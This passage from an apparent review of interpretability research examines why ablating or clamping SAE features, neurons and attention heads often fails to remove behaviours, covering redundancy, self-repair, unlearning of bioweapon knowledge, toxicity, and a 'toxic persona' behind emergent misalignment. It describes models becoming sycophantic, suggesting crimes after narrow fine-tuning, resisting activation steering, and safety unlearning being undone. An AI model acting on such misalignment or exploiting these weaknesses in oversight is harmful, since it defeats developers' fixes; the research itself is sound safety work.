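If several features and the remainder share a concept, removing one feature might have little effect. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested this for the simplest kind of feature, one that represents a single word. They analyzed 3.9 million features from six models and three families of SAEs. They then selected features whose direction closely matched the model's own vector for one token, ablated each separately wherever it was active, and recorded the change in that token's logit. For comparison, they ablated other features of similar strength.

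Ablating single-word features lowered the token's logit significantly more than ablating the comparison features in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model with one type of SAE. Single features therefore often contribute something that nothing else fully replaces, but the effects were mostly small. For ordinary nouns, the logit fell by 0.063 on average, which reduces a token's odds by about 6%. For numbers, it fell by 0.522, which reduces the odds by about 41%.

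The effect also depended on depth. With Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, ablating a feature lowered the final logit of the feature's own word by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. But ablating early features changed the later layers much more than ablating late ones did. A small effect on one output is therefore poor evidence that a feature in an early or middle layer is unimportant.

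Cho and colleagues also converted the residual stream immediately after the ablation, at the same layer, into logits as if the model ended there, and ranked all tokens. They counted a token as recovered if its rank number had no more than about doubled, for example if a token in 40th place fell no further than 80th. In Llama 3.1 8B and in DeepSeek-R1 8B, a model of the same design, this happened for 96% to 98% of the features. In the two Gemma 2 models, it happened for 62% to 71%.

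The term "recovery" is misleading here, because no later layer has run at that point. A token keeps its rank because of what was already in the stream, so the test measures redundancy and can't detect self-repair. The test may also overstate how common redundancy is, since a token would also keep its rank if the ablated feature had contributed little to it.

Cho and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how the SAEs were trained. However, the Llama and DeepSeek models had one family of SAEs and the Gemma models had others, so the language models themselves could be responsible. Comparing SAEs on the same model is more informative. In Gemma 3 1B, the rate was 91% with Google's SAEs and 68% with SAEs from another source, so how redundant a feature appears depends partly on the SAE. A developer who found little redundancy with one SAE can't assume the same of another.

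Ablating several features together can do far more damage than ablating one. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports joint ablations of features that help a model pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In one case, ablating nine features at the last token of the prompt reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The researchers kept the remainder, so in this case the remainder and the other features together were not enough to preserve the ability.

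A developer can't predict such joint effects by testing features one by one and adding up the results. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares the predicted and actual effects of combining features. On one set of questions, predictions from single features ranked the combinations by effect with an error of 0.144. Including the effects of pairs reduced the error to 0.061. Across six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 3 1B, the size of an SAE's remainder was almost unrelated to the errors in predicted joint effects.

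In the invented example, clamping either of the two related features alone would only reduce the strength from 10 to 8.5, and the component would still fire. Both features would therefore look irrelevant if tested one at a time. Clamping both of them and the main feature would reduce the strength to 1, which is below the threshold of 3, so the component would not fire.

### The same concept at other layers and positions

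Developers usually work with a separate SAE for each layer, and these SAEs often contain features for the same concept. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matched features between layers of Gemma 2 and found that some persist over several layers. But Google's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs in the collection it used started from the same random seed, which could make features at different layers easier to match.

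Without matching features, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found in *ReSAE* that a linear map from an earlier layer's activation could predict much of a later layer's in Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B. The prediction was less accurate the farther apart the layers were. The later layer's SAE therefore uses some of its dictionary to describe information that the earlier layer's SAE already describes.

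To see how this affects interventions at several layers, they replaced the activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B with the SAEs' reconstructions. They compared the harm to the model's predictions with the sum of the harms from replacing one layer at a time:

interaction = harm from replacing all four layers − sum of the four separate harms

With ordinary SAEs, replacing all four layers at once did much less harm than the sum of the harms from replacing each layer separately, especially when few features were active. We would expect this if the layers share information, because information lost in one layer's reconstruction can't be lost again in the next.

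Poduval and colleagues then trained each later SAE only on the part of its layer's activation that the linear map did not predict. When at least 80 features were active per layer, the interaction moved much closer to zero. At most of the settings they tried, ablating the features linked to a concept also changed that concept more selectively than with ordinary SAEs. The directions in the dictionary still overlapped, but at 80 active features, the average similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbor fell from 0.222 to 0.189.

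A feature that appears in several layers' dictionaries may be a single signal carried forward in the residual stream, rather than a separate route for the behavior at each layer. Subtracting the feature at layer 12 also removes it from the input to layer 18, so if the layer 18 feature only reflects that earlier signal, it weakens too.

The model makes the surviving copies before the clamped layer. An earlier component may have computed something from the user's objection and written it in another direction, or an attention head may have copied the objection to another token. When Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in Gemma 2 2B, ablating features at the word itself had little effect on the answer after layer 17, because attention had already moved information about the word's first letter to the last token of the prompt. A clamp on the word "wrong" in a user's message could also come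 too late. Clamping at an earlier layer might avoid this, but the model may not yet represent the objection there.

Such copies are also redundancy, as long as the model makes them in the intact run too. A developer can easily mistake them for self-repair, because the concept is still present in later layers after the clamp.

### Do later layers write the concept again?

A later layer can also write the concept itself. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) traces a feature in the residual stream after a layer back to similar features in the stream before that layer and in the outputs of its attention heads and MLP. When the researchers switched off these predecessors, the later feature in most cases became inactive only if all of them were off.

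This is one of the few direct tests of whether a feature, not just a logit, survives an ablation. But it doesn't establish self-repair, because the remaining predecessors may have been active all along. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) likewise treats a later feature as the sum of a feature from the residual stream and an update from the layer's MLP. It tests these links by ablating the update and measuring how the later feature changes. If the MLP writes the same update with or without the earlier feature, the later feature can survive its loss without any compensation.

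*Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed all the information about a word's part of speech that a linear probe could read at one layer of a language model, which is more than a single feature. It then trained new probes on each later layer. When the model could see the word, much of the information came back. After removal at any of the first seven layers, accuracy at later layers was only about 6 to 13 percentage points below normal. But when the word was hidden and the model had to infer its part of speech from context, accuracy at later layers stayed between about 33% and 42% after removal at the second layer.

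A plausible explanation is that later layers can work out the part of speech again from the word itself, as long as the word's identity is still in the residual stream. The same could happen in the chat model, where the user's message remains available after the clamp. But later layers may well do this in the intact model too, in which case this would again be an example of redundancy.

Removing a concept from the whole model is complicated because editing one layer changes the activations in later layers. *LEACE* (2023) describes a method that erases a concept one layer at a time, calculating each layer's erasure only after applying the earlier ones. Calculating all the erasures on the intact model and applying them together may leave some of the concept behind. A developer who picks features at several layers from intact runs has a similar problem, because the concept may be in other features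 after the first clamp.

None of this settles whether features have replacements that grow when the original is ablated, a question McGrath and colleagues left open. Earlier studies of self-repair were poorly suited to finding such replacements. Ahmad and colleagues point out that these studies all measured what components add directly to the logits, and that this measure becomes less reliable further from the output. They think this is why every compensating component found so far is in a late layer. Patrawala and colleagues found that some layers write part of the previous layer's contribution when it is missing. This is the closest evidence from the middle of a model, but they removed the previous layer's whole contribution, not a single feature.

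A direct test would clamp a feature and compare how strongly later layers write the same concept with and without the clamp. In the invented example, clamping the feature at zero leaves the concept with a strength of 4 in the stream, and a later layer then adds 1.5, bringing it to 5.5. This is redundancy if the layer also adds 1.5 in the intact model, and self-repair if it does so only after the clamp. The developer can't tell which has happened from the clamped model alone, because the strength is 5.5 in both cases.

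## What happened when researchers tried to change behavior by ablation?

Researchers who try to change a model's behavior by ablation usually measure its final output, such as how many questions it answers correctly or how toxic its text is. They rarely compare the outputs of later layers with and without the ablation. If the behavior persists, the final output alone doesn't show whether later components compensated or the researchers chose a wrong or incomplete target.

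### Removing knowledge of biology

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make two small Gemma models forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. They tested the models on 1,273 multiple-choice questions. The older model, Gemma 2B, answered 44% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 questions for Gemma 2B.

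To choose features, the researchers compared how often each one was active on texts related to bioweapons and on Wikipedia articles. They discarded features that were active too often on Wikipedia and ranked the rest by how often they were active on the bioweapons texts. Whenever a chosen feature was active, they set it to a fixed value, and they left it at zero when it was inactive.

The first example was a feature in the middle of Gemma 2B that was active on text about evolution, natural selection and adaptation. One question was what it means that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The model gave the correct answer with a probability above 99%. Clamping the feature at zero made no noticeable difference, and clamping it at −5 changed very little. Between −10 and −15 the model began to favor a wrong answer, and at about −20 it gave that answer with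 a probability above 99%. The feature's highest value on the biology questions was 10.88, so the clamp had to go almost twice as far below zero as the feature had gone above it.

Farrell and colleagues concluded that clamping at zero doesn't work and that negative values are necessary. The failure at zero could mean that later layers compensated, but the researchers did not measure this and proposed it as future work. A simpler explanation is that the model never depended on this feature for the answer, since a feature for evolution in general is unlikely to contain a particular fact about bats. The success at −20 doesn't show that the model lost the fact, because a clamp that strong adds a large vector that would not normally occur in the model.

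A control experiment supports this doubt. Whenever one of the chosen features was active, the researchers pushed a random feature far below zero instead. In the newer model, Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge and did more general harm, so the direction of the biology features mattered. In Gemma 2B, random features worked just as well as the biology features. The biology features in that model may have done little more than detect biology questions, and any large disturbance may then have been enough to spoil the answer.

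The results also depended on how the researchers asked the question. With the bat question, the clamp changed the answer in 19 of the 24 orders. The model was still right in the other five, which is no better than guessing. For other features and questions, the number of changed answers ranged from 2 to 24. A developer who tested only one order could therefore have concluded that a clamp worked when it rarely changed the answer.

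Clamping 10 to 20 features together removed a significant share of the tested knowledge from Gemma 2 2B. The researchers compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a model's weights to distort its activations on dangerous material. At similar levels of unlearning, clamping did more damage than RMU to answers about history, geography and other unrelated subjects, but less to the model's predictions on ordinary web text. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on which side effects a developer measures. As a side effect, RMU also made Gemma 2B favor option A, which it chose for 62% of the questions after the training, up from 25%.

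Later work has tried to make the clamps more selective. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) attributes the earlier side effects to imprecise interventions. Its method chooses features by statistically estimating their causal link to the unwanted material, then uses a classifier to decide for each input whether to clamp them. The paper reports a significant improvement over earlier SAE methods. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also argues for conditional clamping.

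Conditional clamping reduces harm to unrelated text, but it makes the fix depend on the classifier. If the classifier misses a question, the model answers it as before, without needing any self-repair. Even when the clamp stays on, the suppressed answers may be recoverable, as *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* found for clamps on biology features. Instead of clamping, *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) uses SAE features to decide how to change the model's weights.

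### Stopping a model from writing French

Clamps have worked better when the aim was to change what a model writes. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French. The model still understood French, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, did not drop. The researchers conclude that such interventions change what a model tends to say without removing its knowledge.

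Ablating the feature stopped the model from replying in French, and there is no sign that the rest of the model compensated. That is enough for a developer who only wants to prevent French replies, but it doesn't remove the model's knowledge of French, which it could still understand. The surviving comprehension isn't evidence of self-repair, because the model may never have needed this feature to read French.

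The same distinction applies to the chat model that gives in to users. Clamping a feature might stop it from writing "You are right" while it still treats the user's claim as correct. For example, it could avoid agreeing with a wrong budget figure and then use that figure in its next calculation. This behavior would pass a test that checked only for statements of agreement.

Other results suggest that several features can jointly represent a language. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ablated the two features most specific to each language, one layer at a time. This harmed the models' predictions of text in that language much more than text in other languages, although the size of the effect varied considerably between layers. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several French features together harmed predictions of French text more than their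 separate effects would suggest. Text in other languages showed no such additional harm.

Gong and colleagues found the same pattern for GPT-2 Small's name movers and their backups, but the explanation may be different for the French features. Features in the same layer can't compensate for one another, because the SAE reads all of them from a single activation before the clamp takes effect. If the French features came from one layer, the synergy could reflect redundancy, meaning that later layers need only one of several French signals. Later layers could also have compensated for the loss of one feature but not several. Researchers would have to measure how those layers changed to distinguish between these explanations.

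These results are consistent with the Gemma 3 study because the two experiments measured different things. When a model predicts an existing French text, every previous word is evidence that the text is in French. The language of a new reply is not yet fixed, and one feature may have a large influence on which language the model uses.

### Ablating toxic neurons

In *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) compared ablation with safety training by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of texts to prefer one over the other, and it can make the model's output less toxic. Lee and colleagues had proposed that DPO reduces toxicity mainly by weakening the most toxic MLP neurons. If so, disabling those neurons should work about as well as DPO.

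Yang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters. They used a linear probe for toxic comments to find a "toxic direction" in the residual stream, then ranked neurons by how closely their output vectors matched it. They zero-ablated the highest-ranked neurons and had the model continue 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. An automated service rated the toxicity of the results. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text:

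| Change to the model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.70 |
| 100 most toxic neurons ablated | 0.403 | 21.99 |
| 1,000 most toxic neurons ablated | 0.436 | 27.34 |
| 100 toxic neurons with positive activations ablated | 0.384 | 21.78 |
| 1,000 toxic neurons with positive activations ablated | 0.320 | 30.04 |
| 2,000 toxic neurons with positive activations ablated | 0.319 | 29.07 |
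| DPO training | 0.208 | 23.34 |

Ablating the 100 most toxic neurons reduced toxicity only about a fifth as much as DPO did, and ablating 1,000 reduced it even less. The researchers attribute this to the signs of the activations, although it resembles compensation. Neurons in GPT-2 can have slightly negative activations, and a toxic neuron with a negative activation subtracts from the toxic direction. Setting that activation to zero removes the subtraction and makes the output more toxic.

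Ablation worked better when the researchers disabled only toxic neurons with positive activations. Disabling 1,000 of these reduced toxicity just over half as much as DPO did, but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Disabling another 1,000 barely changed toxicity.

To find out what the ablation was missing, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron wrote along the toxic direction before and after DPO. They added up the changes in all the neurons that became less toxic. Toxic neurons whose positive activations weakened accounted for 31.8% of this total. Another 37.3% came from neurons whose output vectors point away from toxicity. These had been adding to toxicity because their activations were negative, and DPO made those activations less negative. The remaining 30.9% came from neurons that opposed toxicity more strongly after DPO. Switching off toxic neurons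 can't reproduce these last two changes.

The researchers then took the model from before DPO and gave selected neurons the average activations they had after DPO. Changing only the weakened toxic neurons reduced toxicity to 0.335. Adding the second group reduced it to 0.239, and changing all the neurons that had become less toxic reduced it to 0.114, well below the level DPO achieved. These changes hardly affected perplexity. The researchers left unchanged the many other neurons that DPO had made more toxic.

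This is strong evidence that the toxic neurons were an incomplete target, though some compensation may also have occurred. Along the probe's direction, the change in the weakened toxic neurons was about twice as large as DPO's net effect, because increases elsewhere canceled most of the reductions. Yet copying that change into the model from before DPO lowered the toxicity score by only about half as much as DPO did. Later components might have offset some of the change. The probe may also have missed some kinds of toxicity, as the researchers acknowledge, or average activations may have been too crude a substitute for the real ones.

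In a later version of the study, Yang and colleagues used their findings to develop a method of reducing toxicity that needs no training. They slightly changed the activations of about 55% of the neurons, choosing each change to reduce toxicity as measured by the probe. In GPT-2 Medium and three larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced toxicity more than DPO did, with little effect on perplexity and a small loss on another measure of text quality. Many small adjustments therefore worked better than disabling a few hundred neurons.

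Yang and colleagues also question the common practice of choosing what to ablate by testing whether amplifying it produces the behavior. Lee and colleagues had strongly amplified seven toxic neurons in the DPO-trained model and found that its toxicity returned. When Yang and colleagues repeated this, toxicity rose as high as 0.555, above that of the model before DPO. They argue that this doesn't show that DPO works by weakening those neurons, because unrealistically strong activations can cause a behavior through parts of the model that normally contribute little to it. Ablating a feature may therefore not stop a behavior, even if amplifying the feature produces it.

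### Removing attention heads

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) applies ablation to conflicts between a model's memory and its prompt. For example, a document in the prompt might give a company's headquarters as Lyon, while the model learned during training that it is Paris. Some heads promote the answer from the prompt and others promote the answer from memory. The method disables a chosen percentage of the heads that promote answers from the unwanted source, without changing the model's weights.

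To choose the heads, the researchers first estimated each head's importance from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. These estimates also included the influence of other heads, so the researchers then used path patching, which changes one head's output at a time while holding all other heads at their values from the original run.

Path patching shows more clearly what a head contributes by itself, but it excludes any response from other heads. A head could therefore rank near the top and still have little effect when removed. The ranking identifies heads that push the model toward an answer, but the developer has to run the ablated model to learn how much of that push remains.

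*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examines conflicts within a model's memory, where training has taught it two incompatible answers to the same question. The researchers selected the 30 heads that contributed most to each answer. Intervening on these heads worked better than intervening on a whole layer, which has about as many heads, so the comparison shows the benefit of a better-chosen target. Most of the selected heads were in the last layers, where few later components remain to compensate.

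Both methods of choosing heads rank them only by their effect on competing answers, so a head that also supports other abilities could rank as high as one that doesn't. Li and Subramani ran into this problem when they disabled whole circuits.

### Suppressing a misaligned persona

Some of the largest effects come from work on emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of about 6,000 examples, such as insecure code or incorrect advice on car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

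They looked for the cause using a middle-layer SAE with about 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose average activation on 44 test prompts had increased most after fine-tuning. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each feature by adding its direction to the activations at every token, and kept the ten features that caused the most misalignment with no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

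The most effective feature was one they called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards by asking it to play a character. Subtracting the feature's direction at this one layer suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers again used the strongest intervention that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less, so they accepted some damage to the model's other behavior.

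Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar effects in four models with public weights. Steering with individual features returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment, and produced rates of up to 62% in models that had not been misaligned. The result therefore isn't specific to GPT-4o or OpenAI's SAE.

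Wang and colleagues at OpenAI describe their case as relatively easy. They already knew which behavior to look for, and another model could recognize it reliably. They also had a copy of the model from just before the bad training, so they could see which features had changed. The developer of the chat model may not have such a copy. If the chat model learned to give in to users gradually over a long training run, thousands of other features will have changed as well.

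Suppressing one feature may also leave other kinds of misbehavior in place. Steering GPT-4o toward the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't make its answers less accurate, while steering it toward a feature related to sarcasm and satire did reduce accuracy. Models trained on different bad examples activated different combinations of these features, so suppressing a feature that works well for one model may remove less of the misbehavior in another.

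A low misalignment score doesn't prove that the persona is gone. When the OpenAI researchers mixed correct and incorrect training examples, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with as little as 5% incorrect data, while the model's misalignment score was still zero. In these experiments, misalignment appeared only when incorrect examples made up at least a quarter of the health data or three quarters of the code data. An intervention could likewise bring the score down to zero but leave the feature more active than it was before the training on incorrect data.

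### Why some interventions worked better

Farrell and colleagues and the OpenAI researchers each changed one layer, so the number of layers doesn't explain why their results differ. Farrell and colleagues found no effect when they set one feature to zero, while the OpenAI researchers suppressed misalignment. How far each team moved the activation seems to matter more. Subtracting a feature's direction at every token also counteracts related features that point partly the same way, which setting the feature to zero doesn't do. OpenAI's ten features overlapped in this way more than random features would.

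The researchers also chose their targets differently. OpenAI's final ten features had all changed the model's behavior when the researchers steered with them. Farrell and colleagues selected features that were often active on a topic, and Yang and colleagues selected neurons that resembled a probe. Neither criterion tests whether the behavior depends on the chosen features or neurons. Testing a feature's effect is more reliable, but amplifying it can still be misleading, so the OpenAI researchers also subtracted each feature's direction in the misaligned models.

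The kind of behavior probably matters too. Writing in French or speaking like a villain is a general tendency that affects a whole reply, so a single direction could plausibly control much of it. Knowledge of biology consists of many separate facts, which the model may store in different places. No study has varied the target, the strength of the intervention and the kind of behavior one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

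Removing a direction at every layer is more thorough, because it also removes anything that later layers write along that direction. Farrell and colleagues describe how Arditi and Chughtai did this to a model trained with RMU, a safety measure that suppresses certain knowledge. Removing one direction from all of the model's intermediate activations restored a significant fraction of that knowledge, which shows that much of RMU's effect depended on a single direction.

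None of these experiments isolates self-repair. An incomplete or poorly chosen target can usually explain why a behavior survived. Even when a behavior disappeared, later layers may have partly compensated, but too weakly to restore it at the intervention strength the researchers used.

### Recovery during generation

A model can also recover from an intervention through the text it writes. Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, the run through all the layers that produces one token. But a reply of several hundred tokens requires several hundred passes, and each pass uses all the text so far as input. The model can therefore detect a problem in what it has already written and correct it in the rest of the reply.

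McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied this by adding a disturbance instead of removing a component. They gave five Llama and Gemma models 38 prompts asking for explanations of various subjects. During each reply, they steered the model toward an unrelated topic by adding an SAE feature's direction at every token. Another language model divided the replies into attempts and scored them. The researchers adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

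In one example, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while steering it toward the topic of body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability, although the steering was still active. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, though the second included an irrelevant law from optics.

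Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 70B openly started again in 7.4% of its steered replies and improved on its first attempt in 3.8% of all steered replies. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 replies without steering contained a restart. The count includes only recoveries stated in the text, so it misses any in which the reply gradually returned to the subject.

The researchers tested whether the model needs to detect the steering to restart. They gave an unsteered copy the beginning of an off-topic reply and let it continue. It tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in this test, so reading the off-topic text is enough to cause a restart. About 95% of the unsteered copy's attempts succeeded, but only about half of the steered model's did, because the steering continued to interfere after the model had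 changed course.

It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic afterwards. Once it has written a few relevant sentences, those sentences might guide the rest of the reply. To measure this effect, McKenzie and colleagues took 447 recoveries and compared the relevance of three kinds of text, all written under the same steering:

| Text written under steering | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| A reply with nothing before it | 8.7 |
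| The continuation of an on-topic passage from an unsteered run | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after it corrected itself | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage was as long as the model's corrected text but produced only about half as much improvement, so length and topic can't explain all of the correction's effect. The correction may activate internal mechanisms that resist the steering, or a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" may be a stronger cue than ordinary text on the subject. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

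McKenzie and colleagues also used ablation to look for the features involved. They found 26 candidates by comparing which features were active when answers were paired with their own questions and when they were paired with the wrong ones. Clamping all 26 at zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of replies and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. It did not make the first attempts worse. Clamping random features of similar strength and frequency didn't reduce recoveries.

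The 26 features contribute to self-correction, but about three quarters of the restarts still occurred without them. Here too, the result can be explained by an ablation that missed some of the features involved. About half of the candidates were more active on relevant answers than on irrelevant ones. Other features may also have been enough to trigger a restart, particularly since the model could still read the off-topic text.

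The researchers distinguish this kind of recovery from the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate silently. In the few models tested, the two also relate differently to model size. Larger Pythia models recovered a smaller share of their loss within one forward pass, but among the models McKenzie and colleagues tested, only the largest recovered at a substantial rate. They can't say whether size is the reason, because that model also differed from the others in its design or training. A model with weak self-repair within a pass may still recover over a longer reply.

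A behavior can also persist despite a clamp through the text the model generates. Suppose the developer clamps the disagreement feature in a middle layer. Earlier layers still process the user's objection and everything the model has written since as they normally would. If the model defends its answer in its first sentence but concedes in its second that the user "has a point", it can build on that concession in every later token, even though the clamp may have worked as intended on the first few.

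Instructions can make recovery more common. When McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to stop and return to the subject after any digression, it restarted in 31.7% of its replies, and successful recoveries rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. A fix tested with one set of instructions might therefore behave differently with another. But all these experiments steered models toward irrelevant topics, and the recoveries brought them back to what the user had asked for. The researchers have not yet tested whether models also resist steering meant to make them safer or more honest.

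## What does the effect of an ablation show about a fix, and which tests show more?

The effect of an ablation depends on the rest of the model as well as the ablated part, and a developer who overlooks this can make two mistakes. If ablating a component changes little, the developer may dismiss it as unimportant, although another part of the model may have compensated for its loss. If clamping a feature improves a few test conversations, the developer may conclude that the behavior is gone, although the clamp may have blocked only the mechanism that produced it in those conversations.

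### Two components that are each enough

Suppose two components have strengths a and b, and the behavior is as strong as the stronger of the two:

behavior = max(a, b)

If a and b are both 1, the behavior, max(a, b), is 1. Ablating either component alone leaves it at 1, while ablating both reduces it to 0. The individual effects add up to 0, but the joint effect is 1. A developer who tested each component separately would dismiss both, although nothing else produces the behavior.

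The result is different if the behavior needs both components or simply adds them up. The table gives the fall in the behavior after each ablation, with a and b again starting at 1:

| Behavior | Ablating a | Ablating b | Ablating both | Joint effect minus the two single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b): either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| min(a, b): both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
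| a + b: contributions add | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When a behavior needs both components, ablating either one removes it, so each seems to account for the whole behavior and the developer only has to ablate one. When either component is enough to produce the behavior, the developer has to find and ablate both.

Ablation effects are also misleading when the components have unequal strengths. With a = 1 and b = 0.6, ablating a lowers the behavior by only 0.4, so a looks less than half as important as it would be by itself. Ablating b does nothing, so b looks useless.

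The first row fits redundancy, but self-repair can produce the same numbers. Gong and colleagues describe a main path with strength q and a backup with strength b, where the behavior is q + (1 − q) × b. While q is 1, the backup is multiplied by zero and has no effect. If q falls to 0, the backup supplies the whole behavior. They use this example to prove that, in the intact model, a backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same lack of effect when ablated. Testing components one at a time in the intact model therefore can't tell them apart.

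A yes-or-no score can also produce the result in the first row when contributions simply add. Suppose "right" has a lead of 0.8 logits, and two heads each contribute 0.5 to that lead. The model still gives in if the developer ablates either head, and stops only if both are ablated. If the developer records only whether the model gives in, neither head seems to matter alone, even though ablating either one lowers the lead by 0.5 logits.

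For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend a continuous measure such as the logit difference when searching for components. A discrete measure may miss components that contribute, or attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to change the answer. They consider accuracy more suitable for a final check, when what matters is whether the model answers correctly.

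### Putting a component back

The opposite experiment, restoration, starts with a prompt on which the behavior doesn't occur. The researcher copies one component's output from a run where the behavior occurs into this "corrupted" run and checks whether the behavior appears. Heimersheim and Nanda describe ablation as a test of whether a component is necessary and restoration as a test of whether it is sufficient.

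If either of two components is enough, both are at 0 in the corrupted run, and restoring a gives max(1, 0) = 1. Restoring b does the same, so this experiment finds both components that single ablations missed. If both are needed, the result reverses, because restoring only one gives min(1, 0) = 0:

| Arrangement | Ablate one component in the normal run | Restore one component to the corrupted run |
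|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | No change | Behavior returns |
| Both are needed | Behavior stops | No change |
| Contributions add | Behavior weakens | Behavior partly returns |

The two prompts determine which components the experiment can find. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Exchanging activations with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that process the landmark, while exchanging them with an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that respond to the language. The developer of the chat model could compare a conversation in which the user writes "I think that's wrong" with one in which the user writes "I think that's clear". If the two conversations also differed in tone or length, the experiment would also pick out components that respond to those differences.

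Restoring a component can overstate its importance, because a late component's output already depends on what earlier ones computed. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize", although in a normal run the neuron depends on the head.

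Restoration also works better for redundancy than for self-repair. It copies a component's output from the intact run, so it adds little when the component is a backup that did little in that run. In GPT-2 Small, Gong and colleagues found that the backup name movers together add 0.57 to the correct name's lead in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers are ablated. Restoring their intact outputs would therefore directly supply only about a third of what they can contribute.

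### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply these three arrangements to the connections in a circuit. In an OR gate, a component works if any of its inputs is present. In an AND gate, it needs all of them. In an ADDER gate, the inputs contribute independently. They prove that ablation can find every input to AND and ADDER gates but not OR gates, while restoration can find every input to OR and ADDER gates but not AND gates.

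A connection therefore belongs to an AND gate if only the ablation search finds it, to an OR gate if only the restoration search finds it, and to an ADDER gate if both find it. Chen and colleagues checked this on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small by removing either one or two connections into the same component, with 30 repetitions for each component. For AND gates, removing two connections changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two changed the output much more than removing one.

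They also compared the gates with the known circuit for this task. The inputs to an OR gate almost always came from components with the same function, which suggests that these components are interchangeable. AND gates typically took their inputs from components with different functions.

Explaining a behavior and removing it require different sets of components. Suppose a behavior depends on an AND gate with inputs A1 and A2, and an OR gate with inputs A3 and A4. To reproduce the behavior, a circuit needs A1, A2 and either A3 or A4. To stop both gates, a developer has to remove A3, A4 and either A1 or A2. A small circuit that reproduces the behavior perfectly may therefore leave out a component that can keep the behavior going after the others are removed.

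Chen and colleagues found this difference on three tasks in GPT-2 Small. They compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections found by ablation alone with circuits of the same size found by combining ablation and restoration. Removing the circuits found by the combined method hurt performance on the tasks more, but both kinds of circuit reproduced the model's original behavior about equally well. A developer who has shown that a circuit can produce a behavior therefore still doesn't know whether removing the circuit will stop it.

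Repeating the search can reveal signs of an input that the first search missed. Many search methods keep only one input to an OR gate, and which one depends on the order of the search or its random starting values. Chen and colleagues ran searches with 30 different random seeds. For the indirect-object task, using the most variable method and circuits of 5,000 connections, two circuits found by ablation alone differed in about 510 more connections than two combined circuits did. If a second search of the chat model flags a different head, both heads may be inputs to an OR gate.

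The sorting is approximate because it assumes that the two searches are equally strict. To meet this assumption, the researchers kept the same number of connections from each. The number of gates of each type also depended heavily on the search method, so the counts reflect the method as well as the model.

*CLUE* (2025) applies the same logic to unlearning, with one circuit for what the model should forget and another for what it should retain. It treats ADDER gates as OR gates in the forget circuit and as AND gates in the retain circuit. Both choices are cautious, because stopping an OR gate requires removing all its inputs and preserving an AND gate requires keeping them all.

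### Uneven importance

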